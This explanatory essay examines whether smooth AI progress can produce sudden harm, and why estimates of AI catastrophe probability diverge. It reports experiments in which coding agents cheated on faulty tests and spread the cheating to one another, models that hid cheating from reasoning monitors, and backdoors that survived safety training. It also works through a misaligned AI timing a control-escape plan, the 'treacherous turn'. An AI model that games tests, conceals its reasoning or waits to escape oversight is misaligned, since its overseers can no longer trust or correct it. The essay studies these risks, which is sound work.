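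The invented society described earlier, which repairs 5 per cent of its capacity a year and loses h points to various harms, shows the effect. Suppose a minor shock lowers it by one point from its maximum of 100.

| Yearly harm (h) | Level below which it cannot recover | Time to regain the lost point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 1 year |
| 4.5 | 90 | 2 years |
| 4.9 | 98 | 14 years |

In all three cases, the society's capacity stays at 100 between shocks, so a graph of it would look healthy even though the slower recoveries are a warning sign.

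Scientists can look for the same effect in regular measurements, without timing each recovery. If a fraction α of a disturbance remains at the next measurement, then α is also the correlation between one measurement and the next, and random shocks of a fixed size produce a variance proportional to

1 / (1 − α²)

As α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, each measurement resembles the last one more closely and the variance roughly quadruples. Scheffer and colleagues pointed to rising correlations before several abrupt changes in the ancient climate.

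In principle, something similar should happen as AI research approaches self-sustaining acceleration from below. If each improvement leads to another half as large, 3 per cent of the original effect is left after five development cycles. If each leads to another nine-tenths as large, 59 per cent is left. A company could therefore try to measure how long the benefit of a one-off boost lasts. But five cycles of six months take two and a half years, and the research process would have changed by then. The method also works best on long records of a system fluctuating around a steady state, whereas AI companies have short records of rapid growth, with a few models a year. The method therefore seems unlikely to give a usable warning.

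Some transitions give no such signal even with perfect data. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings explained in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) that a large random shock can knock a system out of a stable state that was not weakening. With h at 4, the invented society would recover from each one-point loss within about a year but not from a single shock that took it from 100 to 75. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings warned against testing these methods only on systems known to have collapsed. Some of those systems collapsed by chance, and selecting them can make random drift look like a warning signal.

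### Slowing down without a warning

A company that cannot count on a warning could still slow down early to leave room for error. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a modest slowdown on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

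In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or at most about 7 per cent of the delay. A small effect is plausible, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its rivals have made no matching commitment. The delay could still be worth having if Anthropic's staff use it to fix weaknesses that they would otherwise have carried into the next model.

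## Whether smooth progress can still cause sudden harm

The attacker in the earlier example grew stronger steadily but did harm suddenly, because the only defence was a single wall. Few real defences are that simple, but steady progress could lead to a jump in harm in other ways. A plan might work only if every step does. Bad behaviour might spread from one AI agent to the next. A misaligned AI might also behave well until it expected to win. This last possibility would do the most to hide a coming catastrophe, but it has the least direct evidence.

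### Long chains of steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish the task only 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9^50). At 99 per cent per step, it will finish about 60 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens if the error rate keeps halving.

| Errors per 100 steps | Chance of finishing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
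| 20 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 2.5 | 28% |
| 1.25 | 53% |
| 0.6 | 73% |

The error rate falls at a steady pace, but three halvings turn an AI that almost never finishes the task into one that finishes it more than half the time. The chance of success depends roughly on the number of steps multiplied by the error rate, so a 500-step task follows the same curve a little over three halvings later, with no steeper a rise.

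How sudden this looks depends on how long it takes for errors per step to halve. Each halving doubles the length of task that an AI can complete with 50 per cent success, which is the length METR measures. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the original data show this length doubling smoothly about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, success on the 50-step task takes 21 months to rise from 0.5 to 53 per cent. At the more recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, it takes 13 months. That is fast but not overnight, and real success rates could rise earlier and less steeply, because the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the AI can't correct them.

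### Emergent abilities

Similar arithmetic underlies a long dispute over "emergent abilities" in language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. Nobody could have predicted these jumps by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores, so it seemed that further scaling might bring more of them.

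In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers had marked the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that measures such as exact match can jump because they give no credit for a nearly correct answer. The probability a model gives each correct piece of the answer improves smoothly across the same models. If a model's chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, its share of perfect answers rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent emergence in networks that process images.

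*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a later survey, disputes the idea that the jumps "evaporate" with a better metric and lists tasks where they remain, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. Du and colleagues objected in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that a smooth metric can improve without the model learning anything useful. One such metric is the Brier score, on which lower is better. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that always picks the first option with complete confidence averages 1.5 and one that gives every option equal probability averages 0.75, though neither does better than chance.

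Du and colleagues also found that abilities appear when a model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls to a certain level. According to a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), this threshold remained even with continuous metrics. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, so if Du and colleagues are right, a smooth improvement in loss sometimes produces an abrupt change in what a model can do. Schaeffer's explanation probably accounts for many of the original examples, but not all.

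### When nearly right counts for nothing

A jump that comes from an all-or-nothing metric still matters if the harm is all-or-nothing too. A safe with a ten-digit code stays shut until all ten digits are right, so a burglar's accuracy per digit can rise smoothly for years before the safe opens. The smooth metric is useful mainly for forecasting. Someone who knows how many steps an attack needs, and how reliable AI is at each, can work out roughly when the attack will start to succeed. But people seldom know either number for an attack that nobody has carried out.

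The history of aircraft shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, which ocean liners matched within a few years, but it could travel only hundreds of feet. Planes then steadily gained speed and range, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when a plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles non-stop. By then planes were so much faster than ships that the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the record liner. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, identifies the same pattern in long-range missiles. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace thinks that somebody watching rockets improve faster than planes could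 have predicted this.

### How often technologies jump

These cases come from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), in which the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in past technologies as a guide to AI. AI Impacts measures each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. If a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be well outside it.

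AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found ten events that caused large and robust discontinuities, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and a new class of superconductors. About a third of the trends contained at least one discontinuity, but this share overstates how common they are because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to have them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies.

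The kind of trend mattered a good deal. The table includes smaller and less certain discontinuities as well.

| What the trend measures | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 13 | 4.6 |
| A physical quantity, such as the brightness of a lamp | 8 | 4 | 1.0 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
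| Other | 8 | 1 | 0.6 |

Jumps were most common in single features, which engineers can push to extremes at the expense of everything else. Two enormous jumps of this kind had fairly little effect. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

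Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half to twice the strength of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. They depended on a physical threshold, the mass needed for a chain reaction, and on a sudden increase in spending. AI Impacts still found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. But an attacker who needs one devastating feature may not care about the price, so the smoother record for overall performance is only partly reassuring.

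AI Impacts studied only two AI trends among its 38, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in labelling images from 2010 to 2012. Neither had a discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and both date from before AI did much AI research. The finding more relevant to recursive self-improvement is that 15 of the 38 trends sharply changed their rate of growth, and in 14 of those the change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds up, a jump is often the start of a period of faster growth.

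The size of a jump also depends on what people expected. Measured against an exponential trend, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and against a curve that reflects this, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Someone who already expects AI progress to accelerate will similarly see fewer jumps than someone who expects it to continue at a constant rate.

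### One benchmark and the broad indices

Scores on one test, ARC-AGI-3, rose very steeply during 2026, while overall progress was much steadier. The test consists of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out both the rules and the goal by playing. The table compares scores on the test's standard setup with the much broader Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Epoch index |
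|---|---|---|
| Best available in March 2026 | under 1% | 159 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 166 |

The broad index shows no jump in September, although ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes that month's result as a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the leading models up to June, rising by 14 points a year, and the line reaches about 165 in early September. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports 166 for Astra, which is well within the expected range. Progress over the autumn was similarly gradual on a second broad index, where Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, five points above GPT-6 Astra.

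The two patterns are compatible. Epoch AI relates scores on each benchmark to general capability with an S-shaped curve, and where the curve is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. A curve of this shape drawn through the July and September results would give a model at 159 on the index a score of just under 1 per cent, which fits the March scores. The curve fits less well afterwards. If the index kept to its trend, the curve would predict about 90 per cent by November, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent.

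Part of the rise also came from the test conditions. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* blames GPT-5.6 Sol's low score partly on a setup that discarded its reasoning and cut off older parts of the conversation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that using one standard setup keeps comparisons fair. Both have a point, but the choice of setup has a very large effect on scores. GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, depending on its reasoning effort, and at least 96.7 per cent at every effort level on the setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A setup that holds scores down can make an ability that has existed for a while appear to arrive suddenly.

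There is no good reason to treat the index as the true measure and ARC-AGI-3 as the distortion. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that statistical assumptions determine the spacing of points on Epoch's scale, much as they do for IQ. Epoch AI says that five more points once corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task AI could do, so a straight line on its index is an exponential on METR's scale of task length. Neither scale measures harm, and high scores may not carry over to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees.

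In cybersecurity, the real-world effects have looked more like a jump. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. Defenders had the model first, and Anthropic's partners had been using it to find and fix flaws. But they had probably spent far more on looking, so it is unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, as Against Moloch's *AI Radar #31* notes. Its lead was clearer in turning flaws into working attacks, where it was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The surge in disclosures shows how quickly effects can follow once a model is good enough to be worth a large budget.

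### Cheating that spreads

Harm could also rise suddenly with no change in capability if one agent's misbehaviour spread to the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to cheat on the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass.

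When agents running on the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, where anything that passed the visible tests was automatically labelled as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file.

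| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first example had most of the effect. Luna's high starting rate of cheating probably came from telling agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of the 68 agents that were told this and worked alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a team that was not told this and had no earlier code to look at.

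Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that any cheat, even a rejected one, shows other agents a method that works, and that an accepted cheat also acts as permission. A warning from an honest agent was much more effective if it came early. In teams with one cheat on file and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In another experiment, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

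Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for those without one.

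The planted cheater cannot have started all of the cheating, because it had only six neighbours and about 21 of the 191 remaining agents (11 per cent) cheated. In another experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised the rate of cheating from zero to 14 per cent. Agents that kept watching honest work fail seem to have started cheating independently and then copied one another.

These are the most direct experiments on any of the mechanisms, and they show that a group of agents can change its behaviour abruptly while every model in it stays the same. A company that tests its models one at a time could miss this, and companies already run thousands of agents together, as OpenAI did for its Navier–Stokes proof. But the cheating spread across the networks gradually enough for an observer to catch, and it did not last. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents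 followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The tasks were all programming problems in which cheating did no damage, so it is still unknown whether agents would copy something seriously harmful as readily.

### Waiting for a good chance

Attacks that rarely work usually give some warning. If a thousand groups try a plan with a 0.5 per cent chance of success, about five will succeed and 995 will fail, and investigators can learn from all of them. A weak AI that could judge its own chances might never make the early attempts, and might behave well only until it could win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and MIRI has warned of it too.

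A misaligned AI that waits until it is likely to succeed may give no warning through earlier failed attempts. Suppose it has a 50-step plan for escaping its developers' control, and values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued good behaviour at 50. It will act only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. While it makes ten, five or even 2.5 errors per hundred steps, it does nothing. At 1.25 errors its chance is 53 per cent, and it makes its first attempt. That attempt is the first visible sign of trouble, and it is more likely than not to succeed.

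When the AI acts depends largely on how much it expects to gain by waiting. If its developers were about to replace it, continued good behaviour might be worth only 5, and it would then act at an 8 per cent chance of success and probably fail visibly. An AI that overestimated its abilities would also reveal its intentions early. With many misaligned systems in use, at least one might well be that desperate or overconfident, unless they were all copies of the same model and made the same judgement. So a world with a treacherous turn could still have warning shots, but it would be unwise to count on them.

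Experiments support parts of Bostrom's story. Vaid cites a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues trained models while a monitor read their reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found in 2026 that concealment can arise even when training penalises only a model's final actions, and that it can carry over to new tasks. Other researchers have trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, and found that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour.

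In these experiments, however, either the penalties taught the models to conceal what they were doing or the researchers chose the trigger. A real treacherous turn would require an AI to acquire a lasting goal of its own, work out that patience would serve it, behave well through months of use and judge correctly when it could win. So far, only argument supports the idea that an AI would do all of this. The argument is reasonable, since a capable system with such a goal would have reason to wait, but it doesn't establish how likely an AI is to acquire the goal.

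Good behaviour in tests cannot show that an AI is safe, because an AI waiting for a chance to do harm would also pass. Other evidence would be needed, perhaps from a model's internal workings. Vaid tried this on a small scale by training a probe on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B to detect when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission, the probe read 0.49 when the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without a label. But this was a small open model with no apparent reason to hide anything, and a probe that works on it might not work on a model that had such a reason.

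## Why estimates of the probability of catastrophe disagree

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe range from well under 1 per cent to more than 50 per cent, partly because people are answering different questions. Some estimates cover only extinction, while others cover any permanent loss of control, and the period considered may end in 2070, in 2100 or thousands of years from now. But people also disagree widely when they answer the same question, because nobody has observed runaway AI research or a misaligned AI waiting for a chance to act, and no theory reliably predicts what would happen next.

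### Three ways to get a probability

A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting how often something happened in similar cases, calculating it from a model that has passed tests, or relying on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor examined all three methods in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and concluded that none gives a usable estimate for extinction from AI.

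Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the class takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only about 20 per cent. For AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people, but we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The choice of class can also decide the answer in advance. Of the 50 past technologies mentioned earlier, about a quarter had a big discontinuity and none wiped out humanity, so the same list can make a sudden jump look fairly likely and extinction look impossible.

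Deaths that AI has already caused don't help much to estimate the risk either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that there are too few to establish a trend. A trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI, not the future systems that people worry about.

Models work well for estimating the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have never observed an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but they can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI researchers also have equations, including the ones for returns to research, but nobody has tested them on a real self-sustaining acceleration, and they predict the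 speed of progress, not the harm it does. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that we lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes.

That leaves judgement as the basis for estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Weather forecasters have good judgement partly because they find out the next day whether they were right, but people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe get no such feedback.

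### Should governments use the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on these forecasts, but not to researchers or companies making them, and they accept that people can sensibly give probabilities to unique events. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the release of open models, owes those people a reason they could accept, and that a number with no method behind it isn't one. Officials may also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent, but Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower.

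The best reply to the claim that nobody can estimate the risk is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a six-month pause in AI development would cost $500 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe whose damage a government values at $500 trillion. The pause is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 0.2 per cent. Officials who reject the pause as too expensive are therefore treating the risk as lower than that, even if they say it can't be estimated. If they stated their figure, others could challenge it.

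Officials might also reject the pause because they doubt it would work or think it unfair, so their decision seldom reveals an exact probability. Still, the reply shows that uncertainty alone doesn't favour letting AI companies continue. Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. They had written that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, and Englander asked how they could know this if forecasts were so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and Englander thought the policies should also help if it were high.

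Another reader pointed out that forecasters often don't make clear what precautions their probabilities assume. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to stop it, then work out how much a deflection mission would reduce that chance. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Two forecasters could agree on every technical question and still give very different numbers if one expects people to respond well to early failures and the other does not.

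### Multiplying premises

Breaking the question into parts can make judgement easier to check. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out six premises, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can feasibly build AI that plans strategically and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% |
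| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Recent progress in AI has made the first two premises look much more likely, and treating them as certain while leaving the other four unchanged brings the estimate to 10 per cent.

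The dispute over whether danger would come suddenly or gradually mostly affects the fifth premise. Someone who expects a long series of visible, limited failures might give that premise a probability of 10 per cent, which would cut Carlsmith's original total to 1.3 per cent. Someone who expects no warning might give it 90 per cent, which would raise the total to about 12 per cent, nine times as high, even if they agreed on all the other premises.

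In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the four survival stories mentioned earlier: technical limits, a ban, alignment and reliable detection. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. They calculate the chance of this by multiplying the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed.

If each story has a 50 per cent chance of coming true, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent (0.5^4). A pessimist who gives each story 10 per cent gets 66 per cent, and a strong optimist who gives each 90 per cent gets 0.01 per cent. A ninefold difference on each story becomes a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of destruction. Smaller differences matter too. Someone unsure whether to give each story 5 or 25 per cent is left unsure whether the chance of destruction is 81 or 32 per cent.

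Cappelen and colleagues think strong optimism is unreasonable and that the chance of destruction is at least 5 per cent. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that limits or a ban will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. To get the total below 5 per cent, a person must be more than 75 per cent confident that alignment or detection would work if AI did become that powerful. This calculation is useful for working out what an optimist must believe, but the individual numbers are still judgements. Their estimate also covers thousands of years and includes near-extinction and loss of autonomy, so it should be higher than an estimate for extinction by 2100.

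Multiplying also has a weakness, because the answer depends on how finely the author divides the question. Ten premises at 80 per cent each give 11 per cent, while five give 33 per cent. Adding a fifth survival story with a 50 per cent chance would halve every total above. Carlsmith's chain also leaves out catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking AI, such as terrorists using AI to make a virus or the gradual decline that Kasirzadeh describes, so the overall risk could be higher than his figure.

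Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, objects to reporting an average when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If there is a nine in ten chance that the true risk is 1 per cent and a one in ten chance that it is 50 per cent, the average is 5.9 per cent, although the true risk is most likely 1 per cent. Bates's best estimate for catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 per cent, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3 per cent. Knowing how the possible values are distributed is helpful, particularly for deciding what to research. But anyone who has to act before learning the true risk should still use the average, which is 5.9 per cent in the example, because 59 out of a thousand such situations would end in catastrophe.

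### Months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that paid specialists and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records on questions such as elections and wars) to persuade one another about threats to humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind. After months of discussion, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 12 per cent or more and a quarter giving 0.25 per cent or less. Few people in either group changed their minds.

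The institute then brought together 22 people with opposing views to find out why, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). According to Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the "concerned" group initially put the chance of existential catastrophe at 25 per cent and the "sceptics" at 0.1 per cent. By the end the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics gave weight to the observation that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

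Participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one point. The groups' long-run estimates were much closer. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including major falls in population and very low well-being, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of severe harm from AI and the concerned gave 40 per cent. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous seems to have been about how soon the danger would come and how complete the destruction would be.

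Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk, and compared optimists with pessimists. The two sides rarely differed over current facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the current state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from failures. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, but the finding fits the institute's study and helps to explain why new evidence about current AI changes few minds.

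### What the surveys ask

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half of the respondents in 2023 put the probability of catastrophe at 5 per cent or more. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited, but he declined because he thought the questions took the threat for granted. Some questions required respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine better than people at every task. If many sceptics declined for the same reason as Dietterich, the survey's estimates are too high.

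*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how AI systems answered one of the 2023 questions. Their answers provide little evidence about the risk, because the models learned from the same human debate.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, of more than 4,000 researchers, that points in another direction. In response to an open question about their concerns, researchers most often named malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent), according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". But an open question measures what comes to mind first, and someone who put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent might still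 have written "misinformation". The answers also predate the past year and a half of progress, since Tech Brew (2025) was already reporting the results in April 2025.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is a view about policy and can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. A researcher might want to slow down over a 1 per cent risk, or oppose slowing down despite a 20 per cent risk because they expect rivals to continue.

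The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026 on how the danger from AI depends on the speed of its progress. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2 per cent if progress by 2030 is slow, with AI remaining a capable assistant, and at 10 per cent if progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical work. Both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some experts expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one on that scale could happen.

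The same experts gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters gave 70 per cent. Moderate harm is evidently much less controversial than catastrophe. The five-year limit also excludes most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since people could lose control of their institutions over several decades without mass deaths.

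| Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2022 | disempowerment by power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | extinction or similar disempowerment | none | 5% |
| Cappelen and colleagues, even odds on each story | extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | thousands of years | 6.25% |
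| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Individual researchers often give higher numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 per cent with no stated deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's number is seven times Hubinger's minimum, and Williams's shorter deadline makes the difference larger. If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent over a decade would mean about 1 per cent a year, and 70 per cent over three years about 33 per cent a year.

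### Why track records can't settle it

Forecasters' track records can't easily settle the disagreement, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating a tiny risk. The Brier score is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If an event's true chance is one in a million, a forecaster who says 1 per cent can expect to lose only 0.0001 points compared with one who gives the true chance. A forecaster who says 60 per cent when the true chance is 70 per cent can expect to lose 0.01 points, a hundred times as much. Someone could therefore have an excellent record on elections while exaggerating rare dangers by a factor of 10,000.

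Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the exact probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The first forecaster would need about a trillion questions to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring better under the Brier score, and about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

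Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that no amount of evidence could realistically reveal this kind of exaggeration, because the forecasters they consider spend nearly all their time on ordinary questions. Someone who gave a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated one-in-a-million events would expect about three of them to happen. If none did, which would have only a 5 per cent chance if the forecasts were right, we would have good reason to suspect exaggeration. The obstacle for AI is again the missing reference class, since it is hard to find 300 events similar enough to a takeover for skill at predicting them to carry over.

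They also argue that the logarithmic score encourages forecasters to report the top of their range, since anyone who gives zero to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. In a footnote, they state more accurately that the best strategy is to report the average. A forecaster who finds 1 per cent and one in a million equally plausible should report about 0.5 per cent. That is far above the lower figure, but it isn't an exaggeration if the forecaster really does find both equally plausible.

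Predictions about AI progress are easier to score than predictions of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. Both groups were too sceptical, the superforecasters more so. This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe, to the extent that those estimates depended on slow progress. The error doesn't show whether they were wrong about what powerful AI would do.

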